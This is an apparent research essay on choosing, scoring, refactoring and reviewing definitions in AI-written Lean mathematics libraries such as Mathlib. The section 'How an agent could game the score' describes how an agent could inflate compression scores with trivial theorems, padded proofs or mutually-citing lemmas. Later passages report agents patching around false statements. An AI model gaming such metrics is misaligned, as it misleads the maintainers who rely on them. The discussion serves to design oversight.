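Better tools can also reverse the result. Suppose a new tactic lets a deletion lemma with A take 5 symbols instead of 12. A's total in the first row is then 80 + 50 = 130 symbols, which is lower than B's. Cuijpers had suggested a tactic of this kind for graphs, so a count made before anyone wrote it could have led to the wrong choice.

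The method still rules out some candidates. A definition C that takes 3 symbols per ordinary lemma and 13 per deletion lemma is worse than A at both, so rejecting it requires no prediction. Choosing between A and B does require one. If the first and last rows are the only possible futures, B uses 40 fewer symbols than A in the first and 24 more in the last, so B uses fewer symbols on average if the first has a probability above 24/64, or 37.5%. Nelson, who deletes vertices all the time, and Gouëzel, who never does, would count different lemmas, so they could disagree even if both did the arithmetic correctly. Letting the best score decide therefore mostly moves the argument to which lemmas to count.

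Counting existing proofs also undervalues a definition that makes new ones possible. Min and colleagues point out that major discoveries have often needed abstractions without which people could not even have stated the argument. Grothendieck's étale cohomology, for example, eventually led to a proof of the last of the Weil conjectures. A program that tried to shorten the proofs available before Grothendieck would probably have rejected his definitions because they would have added a lot of text and done little to shorten those proofs.

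### How well Mathlib compresses

Mathematics compresses remarkably well. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured this for the roughly 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems in an October 2025 version of Mathlib. They compared each entry's length as written with its length after repeatedly replacing every name by what it stands for, until only Lean's basic vocabulary was left. Place notation compresses numbers in a similar way, since "1,000" is much shorter than a thousand tally marks.

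The typical entry was about 50 to 120 tokens long (a token is roughly a word or symbol), regardless of how many layers of other entries it rested on. But its expanded length, when written out in full, roughly doubled with every layer. The longest, a result in algebraic geometry, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues argue that this difference between written and expanded length distinguishes the mathematics people value from the far larger mass of valid but pointless deductions.

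Compression seems to measure something about Mathlib as a whole, but we can't yet use it to identify the best definitions. When the researchers counted only definition-like entries as abbreviations, and not lemmas and theorems, they got little compression. They regard working out which entries produce the compression as a central unsolved problem.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), by Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, nevertheless proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for developments that compress well, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable. The paper also remarks that a tidy structure of reusable lemmas seems harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra. An agent that followed this advice too strictly might therefore neglect analysis, one of the most useful parts of mathematics.

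Aryal measured how much of the available compression authors achieve. The study compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, along with Mathlib, two human research projects and some smaller AI-written collections. For each proof, a program removed all the intermediate claims, looked for repeated pieces, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be if each piece worth naming had a name. It then measured how much of that saving the author's own intermediate claims had achieved.

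| Source of the proofs | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss's sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The second column is fairer, because automatic tactics generate repetitive steps that no author could have named. The AI-written proofs still do much worse there. They also contain many claims not worth stating separately. Among proofs of at least ten steps, 40% of those in OpenAI's library would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

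This is good evidence that AI-written proofs were less well organised than human ones this autumn, but much weaker evidence about definitions. The program counts two pieces as a repetition only if they are identical, so it misses a general lemma that someone applies first to integers and then to matrices. Aryal acknowledges this limit, which is serious here because the main purpose of an abstraction is to apply one result to many different cases.

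The measure can also find savings that hardly matter to a reader. One of Mathlib's largest missed opportunities is a proof that a particular 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1. The proof has 561,653 steps when fully written out, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce that to 21,052. This might help a computer, but a mathematician would probably learn little from it.

Another possible score is how closely new code resembles Mathlib. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and measured how well it predicted other code, in bits per token. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI's code scored 7.00 and unseen Mathlib code 5.15, but names accounted for 76% of the difference. Human research code scored 6.67 in general, while the parts written for Mathlib scored 5.15. Aryal concludes that the model measures how well code follows Mathlib's conventions. A library that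 used such a score to choose definitions would favour whatever Mathlib already does.

### Abstractions that AI systems have invented

For years, researchers have been building systems that invent their own abstractions. DreamCoder (2021) solved small programming tasks, searched its solutions for common fragments, and added these to its library as new functions, which it could then use to solve harder tasks. Stitch (2023) found such fragments at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder.

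REFACTOR (2024) applied a similar idea to Metamath, another system for checking proofs. Its developers took proofs that used a human-written theorem, copied that theorem's proof into them, and trained a neural network to identify the inserted steps. On unseen proofs, the network recovered about a fifth of the theorems that people had used. It also proposed 16 new theorems for the existing library, and after the developers rewrote the library to use them, each appeared more than 700 times on average.

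Language models seemed more flexible. LEGO-Prover used them to write lemmas in Isabelle, then stored the lemmas and retrieved them for later competition problems. It achieved the best published accuracy at the time, which its paper attributed to the growing library of reusable lemmas.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked the logs of LEGO-Prover, which had produced more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were given to the model in attempts that solved a problem, and exactly one of those appeared word for word in two solutions. They also searched for the lemmas' names, in case the model had edited the text, and found only a handful more.

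They then stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, and it solved only one fewer on a sample of 12. They also tested TroVE, which writes reusable Python functions to answer mathematics questions. It successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. When they turned reuse off and gave it the same number of attempts, it did significantly better in two of the four subjects.

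Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found in *LLM Library Learning Fails* that LEGO-Prover had done well because it used more computation, not because it reused lemmas. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, while an older method without a library solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods were given the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the older method 23.1%, a difference too small to mean anything.

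These experiments used models that are now very old. They also used collections of unrelated problems, which may have had little in common worth turning into a lemma, as the 2024 paper notes. So they don't show that today's agents can't build a reusable library, and the amount of reuse within Tau Ceti suggests that today's agents can. The warning about evidence still holds. A system can solve more problems after you give it a library even if the library didn't help, so showing that it helped requires checking what the system reuses and comparing it with a system that had the same budget.

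More recent work has tried to teach AI which concepts are worth defining. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts with a few concepts and makes new ones by applying fixed rules. Nine rules produce definitions and four produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle.

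For example, suppose the program has the relation "x times z equals y". One rule inserts "there exists a z such that", producing the concept "x divides y". Another rule counts how many things satisfy a condition, so the program can define the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be 2 gives the primes. But the same rules produce an enormous number of useless concepts, so the program needs a way to decide which concepts to develop.

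Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write short Python programs that score how interesting a concept is. They tested each program by letting it guide the search, kept the best ones, and asked the model to improve them. The model also periodically extracted useful code from the successful programs for later ones to reuse. The search found more known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields with the resulting scores than with scores written by hand.

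This is an advance on a difficult problem, and because the scores are ordinary programs, people can read them and see which concepts they rate highly. But the experiment rewarded a program only for rediscovering concepts on a list that people had drawn up in advance, and not for finding a new concept, even one better than anything on the list. It therefore tests whether AI can learn to recognise the concepts people already like, but can't show whether AI would improve on them.

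Other recent tools reorganise existing proofs. Aryal mentions several, including ProofOptimizer (2025), which more than halves the length of AI-written proofs on competition benchmarks, and a 2026 project that turns generated proofs into reusable lemmas. Shortening a proof is comparatively safe, because the kernel can check that the new proof establishes the same statement. Changing a definition also changes the meaning of every statement that uses it, so the kernel's check no longer shows that the original mathematics has been preserved.

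Researchers have done little systematic testing of AI-written definitions. Min and colleagues found only one benchmark devoted to formalizing definitions, with 56 from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers. It tests whether a model can translate a definition that somebody has already chosen, and there seems to be no comparable test of whether a model can find a better one.

### How an agent could game the score

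Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores that an AI agent could use to find worthwhile mathematics. The first, "taste", is the length of an entry after you expand everything, divided by its length as written. The second, "interest", is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, both as written. Fermat's Last Theorem would have a very high interest score, because its statement is one line and its proof is huge.

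Both scores are easy to inflate. Mathlib contains a theorem named `infinitesimal_zero`, which states that zero is infinitesimal in a number system with infinitely small numbers. It is 8 tokens long as written and about 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols long when expanded, because the number system takes so much work to construct. This trivial theorem therefore gets a taste score of about 4.5 × 10³⁰. An agent could repeatedly get scores like this by stating obvious facts about complicated objects.

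An agent can raise a theorem's interest score just by writing a longer proof. Scoring the shortest possible proof instead might prevent this, but nobody knows how to find that proof in general, and some theorems with short statements and long proofs would still score highly even though few people care about them. Aksenov and colleagues describe a family of such theorems: "this formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols." You can write a very large k in a few characters, but the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as the square root of k. Increasing k therefore produces new theorems with higher scores but no new ideas.

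They suggest improving the scores with a version of PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. An entry would score well if it compressed a lot or if other high-scoring entries depended on it. This should help with isolated curiosities like the ones above, which nothing else uses. But website owners learned to raise their rank by creating pages that linked to each other, and an agent could write thousands of small lemmas that use its preferred definition. Counts of how many theorems a library has about each definition, or how often other files use it, can be inflated in the same way.

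Mathlib's contributors were not trying to maximise any of these scores, so a score might track quality quite well in Mathlib but stop doing so once agents aim for it. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet tested how well their scores agree with mathematicians' judgments, even in the easier case of Mathlib.

None of these scores measures whether a definition is faithful, so a wrong definition can score well, as it can under the total score proposed for merging changes. Carnap's similarity requirement is meant to rule this out, but a program that counts symbols cannot compare a definition with the informal concept. Someone would have to check that each candidate is faithful before comparing lengths.

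Organisers could make a contest harder to game by keeping the test theorems secret until everyone had submitted a definition. They could then give the same AI model the same budget to prove those theorems with each definition, and count how many it proved. Dedecker and Loreaux did something similar by hand when they decided, before designing their functional calculus, which tasks it had to make easy. But somebody would have to restate every test theorem in terms of each definition, and a test with many theorems about deleting vertices would still favour B over A. The result would also depend on the model used, and next year's model might do better with the losing definition.

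## Whether early definitions can be changed later

The best definition today may not be the best one for next year's tools. This matters much less if agents can replace definitions later. Mathlib's contributors have replaced many definitions by hand, and agents began doing some of this work in 2026, so there is now some evidence about how hard it is.

### What a change does to the rest of the library

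Suppose a maintainer changes the earlier definition of an even number from "n = k + k for some k" to "n leaves remainder 0 when you divide it by 2". The definitions are equivalent, so every theorem about even numbers is still true. But the earlier proof that m + n is even stops compiling, because it begins by getting a number a with m = a + a from the definition, and the new definition doesn't provide one directly.

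Now suppose the library had started with the mistaken definition n = 4 * k, and the maintainer corrects it to n = k + k. The same proof compiles before and after, so nobody has to edit the theorem, but its meaning has changed because it now covers 2 and 6. Lean's error messages therefore show which proofs need repair, but not which statements have changed meaning.

Changing a definition can break fewer proofs if proofs rely on interface lemmas instead of using the definition directly. Suppose the library includes a lemma that n is even exactly when n = k + k for some k. If other proofs use the definition only through this lemma, whoever changes the definition only has to prove the lemma again. Asher and Pellegrino give the larger example of the real numbers, which Mathlib constructs from Cauchy sequences (sequences whose terms get closer and closer together). Outside a few files, Mathlib's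 proofs use only standard properties of the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic, so contributors could swap in another construction. Tau Ceti's many private declarations also help, because no other file can depend on them.

### How Mathlib changes its definitions

When Mathlib's contributors rename a definition or theorem, they keep the old name for several months with a marker that gives the new one. Anyone who uses the old name gets a warning instead of an error. When they move a file, they leave a stand-in with the old name so that projects that import it still compile. According to Rothgang and colleagues, the vast majority of what users must adapt to are renames or similarly simple changes.

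Projects outside Mathlib still have to keep up with its changes. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes weekly releases that often rename things and break imports, so many projects stay on one exact version. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to contribute its results to Mathlib.

A marker can't repair a proof that relied on the details of an old definition, so somebody has to go through the library to make larger changes. One such change involved classes, which are definitions that Lean uses to apply general theorems automatically. Mathlib used to have a class for each combination of an algebraic structure and an order, such as `OrderedCommMonoid`. A commutative monoid has an operation that behaves like addition of natural numbers. Five algebraic structures and three kinds of order would require 15 combined classes. Whenever Lean checked whether something was a commutative monoid,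 it searched the ordered versions too.

Yuyang Zhao split these classes up, so that the assumption `[OrderedCommMonoid M]` became

```lean
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The last part is the condition that the operation respects the order. This is longer to write, but Lean can now search the algebra and the order separately. Lean spent 20% less time searching for classes, and Mathlib as a whole compiled 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to the classes for structure-preserving maps, which sped up the searches by 33% and reduced the number of instructions needed to build Mathlib by 19%.

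The combined classes had been a reasonable choice. They were more concise, and the slowdown they caused became a problem only with the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4. So even experts who choose well may need to change a definition later. But both refactors mainly repackaged the mathematics. An ordered commutative monoid is the same object as before, so we can learn little from these figures about replacing one concept with a different one.

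The move to Lean 4 also shows that a large change can leave unfinished work for years. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and the community ported about a million lines in ten months. To save time, contributors left more than 5,000 notes marking places where they couldn't translate the code faithfully. About 1,500 of those notes were still there in the summer of 2025, two years later.

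### Upgrades that agents repaired

In Lean Pool, the archive of mostly independent projects, agents do most of the work of keeping up. When new versions of Lean and Mathlib come out, a program compiles every project with them and assigns each failure to a repair agent. Ilin counted the failures in six upgrades ("rc" marks a trial release):

| Upgrade to Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Share |
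|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

The archive compiled again after each upgrade. In the last upgrade, 95 of the 97 repair jobs succeeded. Further work with agents fixed the other two projects and the problems that appeared when the repairs were combined. The whole upgrade added or removed 5,951 lines, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the archive.

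This is an impressive record, since without repairs half the projects would have been unusable with the new version. But some of the repairs strengthened the assumptions of supporting results, for example by requiring a function to be measurable. A theorem with stronger assumptions applies to fewer cases, and Lean does not report this as an error. Ilin acknowledges that a successful build does not show that every statement is equivalent to the old one.

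These repairs are also easier than replacing a concept inside the archive. By the time the agents start, Mathlib's contributors have already chosen the new definition and proved lemmas about it, and agents can repair most of Lean Pool's projects separately. In a library whose parts depend on each other, somebody would first have to find a better concept, then update each dependent layer in turn.

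Tau Ceti's rules make it harder to replace a widely used definition all at once. Its checks limit a pull request to 3,000 added and 2,000 removed lines, except for updates to Mathlib, and it prohibits pull requests that build on unmerged ones. Agents could still replace the definition in stages, but the old and new versions would have to coexist until they finished.

### Agents that changed the definitions themselves

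*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a record of agents revising a library's own definitions. The agents formalized a large part of finite group theory, in about 994,000 lines, from 15 books and papers that do not always agree. Most of the agents are not allowed to change existing definitions or statements, and a program checks that they haven't. If an earlier definition or theorem doesn't fit the current work, all the other agents pause while a "reconciler" agent takes over. It may rewrite both the earlier material and the current work, but it has to keep the change small, and everything built on them must still compile.

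In one case, an agent translated a theorem and included its conclusions among its assumptions. That made the proof trivial, and nobody noticed the error until a later proof needed the theorem and couldn't use it. The reconciler then compared the statement with the book and corrected it. Szegedy's argument that mathematics is robust would predict this.

In the parts of the project where the reconciler made any changes, it modified 284 of 10,417 declarations (2.7%), counting theorems as well as definitions. Most of the changes were in sections that relied heavily on other sections. In the book that needed the most changes, the reconciler changed nothing in the first five sections, although later sections build on them. Those early sections may have been right, or they may have been too awkward to change under a rule that favours small repairs.

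The agents also had limits. When two books defined the same class of subgroups differently, the agents proved a lemma connecting the definitions and replaced neither. Both books had the same misprint in another part of that definition, and the agents got stuck until a person found it. People also have to handle redesigns that affect distant parts of the library. In the project, 6,016 declarations refer directly to the most widely used definition, that of a class function, and the agents have not replaced anything used that widely.

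In a smaller experiment, an expert decided what to change and AI agents made the changes. For *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, from a textbook proof. The first version had about 5,000 lines and 62 new definitions, and the expert judged only one of those definitions to be well made. The expert spent a week writing a review, and the agents spent about two weeks responding to it.

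The agents made every specific change to theorem statements that the expert requested, even when it required a large refactor. They also moved scattered facts about sheaf cohomology into one file, which made later proofs much cleaner, although lemmas for particular proofs bloated the file. But the definitions as a whole did not noticeably improve, and the agents found few worthwhile generalizations by themselves. For example, they defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups. Someone who needed the concept for rings would have to relate the two versions and transfer every theorem, which Ilin and Nugent say is often harder than starting again.

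The expert was one of the authors, and the result comes from a single theorem formalized with models from last spring. Still, it fits with AutoIP, where agents quickly changed T† once people had specified how.

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model wrote definitions for eight subjects, such as Markov chains and error-correcting codes, from textbook wording. Another agent then used the definitions to state five layers of results, from basic properties to recent research. A set of definitions failed if that agent had to revise it, work around it or state a result unfaithfully.

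Only 40% of the sets passed all five layers, and 50% did for the best models. About 6% of the statements in the first layer caused problems, compared with 11% to 15% in each later layer. So a defect can stay hidden until a lot of work depends on it. Pan and colleagues argue that it then takes more work to repair. This is very plausible, but they did not measure how much work repairs took.

With clearer wording, the pass rate rose to 77.5%, and every set by Fable 5.1 passed. But the wording was adjusted in light of the later results, and people starting a new library don't know which results will come later.

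A cheap early check may be more practical. An AI judge that saw only the definitions was 65% accurate at predicting whether they would pass. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it also saw formal statements of a few basic properties, without proofs. Adding more advanced results did not help. The statements and the judging cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. The exact figures may not hold up, because GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and the agent that stated the later results, and people audited only 20 of the reported problems. But the check is a sensible addition to Szegedy's argument, because it tests a definition before much of the library depends on it.

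### What repair leaves in place

Even if agents could repair every proof overnight, published papers would still be a reason to keep the old definition, because a paper that cites a theorem in Mathlib relies on the definitions as they were at the time. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar problem with collections of test problems. Mathlib's definitions change, several versions of a collection circulate with different corrections, and papers rarely specify which version they used. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by recording the exact version. Tau Ceti asks projects that depend on it to choose a tagged snapshot, but a project that stays on an old snapshot doesn't get the better definition.

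Habits can also outlast any technical reason for them. For a positive whole number n, the gamma function satisfies Γ(n) = (n − 1)!, whereas Gauss used a function with Π(n) = n!. The identity Γ(n + 1) = Π(n) translates between them, so the difficulty of rewriting proofs can't explain why nearly everyone still uses Γ. Some mathematicians defend the shift by one, but students mostly learn it because their textbooks use it. It is unclear how strongly such habits affect formal libraries, and there seems to be no study of how long Lean users keep using a definition after the library replaces it.

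AI models may also depend on existing definitions, because they have trained on so much code that uses Mathlib's. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch, and paired each with an equivalent version that uses Mathlib's definitions. The share of exercises that specialised AI provers solved was on average about 26 percentage points lower with Tao's definitions. General models also did worse with them. GPT-5.1 solved 97 exercises with Mathlib's definitions and 78 with Tao's, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 91 and 69.

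Training may explain the gap, but the test did not isolate its effect. Mathlib has many lemmas about its own definitions, while the models received only what Tao's exercises needed to compile. A person would find that harder too. Some of the gap might disappear if agents first wrote the missing interface lemmas. The models are also about a year old. Since then, agents have proved Fermat's Last Theorem using many definitions of their own, so unfamiliar definitions are no longer much of a barrier for the best systems.

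There is less evidence that models keep reproducing outdated conventions. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which o3-mini was asked for Lean 4 but wrote Lean 3 syntax. The paper suggests this happened because models had seen much more Lean 3. *Lean Refactor* adds that recent models were trained before the latest Mathlib releases, so they could not have learned the newest names. Neither paper measures how often a model chooses an old definition when a better one is available.

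There are also reasons to think such habits fade. Agents now write millions of lines of Lean 4, so the preference for Lean 3 did not last. Web search also helped when Taylor and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rewrite Tao's exercises with Mathlib's definitions. About 60% of its attempts compiled without search, and about 90% compiled with it. Human checkers still found 33 problems in the translations, many of them subtle.

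### A test of replacement

People who want to choose definitions now and revise them later are probably right that rewriting proofs will not be the main obstacle. Their case is weaker on finding a better definition and getting everyone to use it. No experiment has yet covered all three steps together.

Organisers could run a trial to see whether AI agents can change an early definition later. They would choose a definition that, say, ten independent libraries use, and a rival that experts prefer. Replacing `SimpleGraph` with `Graph` would be a good candidate. Many theorems would need an extra assumption, that the graph is simple, to keep their old meaning. Before the agents started, people would select a few hundred theorems and write down how each should be stated after the change. The agents would then get a fixed budget to convert all ten libraries.

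The organisers would count how many theorems the agents returned with the intended statement, how many had become weaker, and how many hours of human help the agents needed. They could compare the effort with that of building the libraries, and repeat the experiment on definitions with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dependents to see whether the effort per theorem rises. In a separate trial, the agents would propose the new definition themselves, and experts would judge it without knowing where it came from.

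A year later, the organisers would check which definition people used in new projects, and which one newly trained models chose without instruction. If the agents had restored nearly everything with a few percent of the original effort, and new projects had moved to the better definition, it would matter much less who chose first. If the proofs had survived but people and models still preferred the old definition, whoever chose first would have kept much of their influence.

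## What overseeing AI-proposed definitions would require

Nobody has yet shown that agents can replace a definition that much of a library uses, so it makes sense to check definitions before other work depends on them. The kernel can't do this. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) addresses whether Lean is reliable, partly by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that mathematicians can translate set theory into the kind of type theory behind Lean, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. This is a good reason to trust the logic, but a faithful translation would carry a bad definition across unchanged.

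Buzzard's November post on Xena lists four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean project before trusting it, beginning with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The answers can be no for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes. Buzzard has no reason to think the untested projects would fail, but he notes that nobody has checked.

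People overseeing a library would have to check whether each Lean definition matches the informal one, and then judge whether it is a good definition to build on.

### The diameter of an unbounded set

The diameter of a set is the largest distance between two of its points, or more exactly the supremum of the distances, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The interval from 0 to 5 has diameter 5. The real line has infinite diameter, because it contains points as far apart as you like. Suppose an AI agent writes this definition:

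```lean
noncomputable def diameter {X : Type*} [MetricSpace X] (s : Set X) : ℝ :=
  sSup {r | ∃ x ∈ s, ∃ y ∈ s, r = dist x y}
```

`sSup` is Mathlib's supremum. For real numbers it must return a real number, so it returns the junk value 0 rather than ∞ when the distances have no upper bound. The 0 does not appear in the agent's definition, and the agent may have overlooked that the definition gives the real line diameter 0.

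Lean accepts the definition, but it makes a statement false that should obviously be true. If a set has diameter at most 1, any two of its points should be within distance 1 of each other. Under this definition, the real line has diameter 0, yet it contains the points 0 and 5, which are 5 apart. An agent that tried to prove the statement would get stuck.

A worse kind of error doesn't stop any proof. "There is an infinite set of whole numbers with diameter at most 1" is false in ordinary mathematics, because such a set has at most two members. With the agent's definition, it is easy to prove by taking the set of all whole numbers. A junk value in a theorem's conclusion can therefore make a false theorem provable. If the junk value is in the assumptions, it can instead make a true theorem false, which a failed proof may reveal.

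One repair is to keep the definition and add an assumption to the theorem, `Bornology.IsBounded s`, which means that the set is bounded. The other is to allow infinite diameters:

```lean
noncomputable def ediameter {X : Type*} [MetricSpace X] (s : Set X) : ENNReal :=
  ⨆ x ∈ s, ⨆ y ∈ s, edist x y
```

The type `ENNReal` contains the nonnegative real numbers and ∞, and `edist` gives distances in that type. The real line now has diameter ∞, which is not at most 1, so the theorem holds for every set. But `ENNReal` is awkward for calculation. It has no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is 0, and people often have to convert back to real numbers.

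Mathlib has both versions of diameter. Its real-valued `Metric.diam` starts from the extended diameter and turns ∞ into 0, so it agrees with the agent's definition on every set. Mathlib's theorem that the distance between two points in a set is at most the set's diameter requires the set to be bounded in the real-valued version, but not in the extended one. Another theorem states that unbounded sets have real-valued diameter 0. So the agent's definition is defensible, and the danger comes from using it without these theorems.

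### Eight checks

A library could put each proposed definition through the following checks, in this order.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and non-examples | Definitions that are plainly too broad or too narrow | Cases nobody thought to try | Suggest examples and prove them |
| Theorems that pin the concept down | Errors that make an expected theorem false | Errors that make a theorem easier | Prove the theorems, preferably ones that people chose |
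| Equivalence with an independent definition | A slip in one version | Mistakes and conventions that both versions share | Write the second version and attempt the proof |
| Tests for empty or trivial statements | Conditions that everything or nothing meets; contradictory assumptions | Substantial statements that are wrong | Nearly all of it |
| Trial development | Missing conditions and awkward designs | The needs of people outside the trial | Write the code, though it may work around a fault |
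| Search for duplicates | Concepts the library already has | Matches in an unfamiliar form | Most of the search |
| Record of rejected alternatives | Choices nobody noticed | Options nobody considered; invented reasons | Draft the record for a person to judge |
| A way to reverse adoption | Nothing, but it limits the cost of a mistake | Statements that change meaning and still compile | Repair the proofs |

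An agent that tests its own definition will probably try the sets it had in mind when writing it, such as intervals. It would be better for someone else to write the examples before seeing the definition, and to include extreme cases, which for the diameter are the empty set, a single point and the whole space. Testing the whole real line reveals the junk value immediately. The empty set gets diameter 0, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should have a diameter.

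Even if nobody thinks to test a definition of diameter on the real line, trying to prove the expected theorems should reveal the problem. A set should have at least as large a diameter as any set inside it, but a definition that gives the line diameter 0 violates this, because the line contains the interval from 0 to 5, which has diameter 5. People can also test whether the theorems are strong enough by deliberately breaking the definition. For example, if "even" is changed to mean "multiple of 4", the sum of two even numbers is still even, so that theorem alone doesn't pin down evenness. Also requiring 2 to be even rules out the altered definition.

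The value of an equivalence proof depends a lot on who wrote the second definition. If another agent also used Mathlib's real supremum, the two definitions would agree perfectly, including on the real line. A comparison with the extended diameter would reveal the difference. Even when two versions are equivalent, a prover may not find a proof. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, took 183 pairs of Lean statements that had passed their AI review and searched for proofs that the statements in each pair implied each other. They found them for all 46 pairs with the same encoding, but for only 67 of the 137 pairs with different encodings. They relied partly on a small, old model, so today's provers should do better.

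The reference version used for comparison may itself be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) traces two apparent AI failures to errors in the reference versions, one of which was a vacuous "if and only if" statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear algebra textbook exercise in which F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The formal version in a well-known benchmark covered only the complex numbers. Experts who had curated the benchmark accepted that version, and a different group later corrected it.

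An agent can test for trivial statements by looking for one object that satisfies the definition and one that doesn't, then trying to prove things that should be false. An agent that proved the claim about infinite sets of whole numbers would have found a serious problem. Simpler automatic checks miss a lot. *Beyond Correctness* reports that its first author read the seven formalizations the system counted as successful and found three that fell short. One had a gap in its central definition, another covered only one direction of an equivalence, and the third made the event and the probability measure trivial. Ilin and Nugent avoided this risk for their main theorem by writing the statement themselves using only Mathlib's existing definitions, so the agent couldn't make it trivial with its own definition. This works only if the library already has the necessary concepts.

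A trial development can expose errors that all the earlier checks miss. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, an agent formalizing a long definition of a proof system left out a restriction on variables that appeared in the last line. Roughly, the restriction lets you conclude that something holds for every x only if you assumed nothing special about x. The agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem about the system, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the difficulty to the missing condition. The paper also reports that agents tend to patch around false statements they inherit, so someone should read the trial's workarounds as well as count its finished proofs.

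Searching for duplicates would have settled the diameter case quickly, because the agent could have used Mathlib's version. Ilin and Nugent's agent defined `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and is unrelated to most of the words in its name. Duplicates like this add clutter, and if someone registers properties for both versions, Lean may fail to recognise that those properties match, even after the two definitions are proved equal.

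Their project also shows why a record of rejected alternatives would help. Mathlib's contributors had chosen one of two ways to represent sheaf cohomology with future uses in mind. The agent used the other for one of its definitions, so later proofs had to deal with both. An agent can easily make up reasons after the fact, so the record should include a working version of each serious alternative and a theorem that was harder to prove with it.

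A library can keep a new definition in an experimental section, supply interface lemmas that make it easier to replace, and review it again before, say, 100 declarations depend on it.

### How well AI reviewers do

Lean Pool has published one of the few records of AI review in regular use. Ilin counts 296 reports that the archive kept, most of which approved the submission. When the latest report recommended changes or further discussion, maintainers merged some submissions and closed others. The problems reported included mismatched statements, duplicate definitions and missing attribution, but nobody independently labelled the reports as right or wrong.

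Lean Pool reviewed some pull requests more than once. In the 69 pairs of reports on the same pull request, the verdicts matched 37 times, or 54%. None of the pairs covered the same version of the code, so some verdicts may have changed because contributors fixed their code between reviews. The review model may have changed too. We therefore can't tell from these pairs how consistent the reviewer was.

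The median estimated price of a review was $0.20 across 285 earlier reports and $89.03 across six reports from a newer system that read large submissions in parts. An $89 review is cheap compared with a week of an expert's time, but there is no evidence yet about how many more errors the expensive reviews catch. The service was no longer running by late September.

Tau Ceti has a prototype that could provide better evidence by having human and AI judges compare pairs of reviews, so that its developers can measure how the choice of model and rubric affects quality. The README gives no results yet. The judges may prefer a confident, well-written review even if it misses the main error, so the developers could also plant mistakes in definitions and count how many each reviewer finds.

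Researchers have tested AI judges more carefully on whether formal statements are faithful. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in testing definitions separately. The judges were right 68% to 86% of the time on definitions from graduate textbooks. The best result came from GPT-5.2 with a prompt that included examples from the same collection.

Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a statement only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, the rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in 76% to 91% of cases, so by this measure the rule did about as well as a person.

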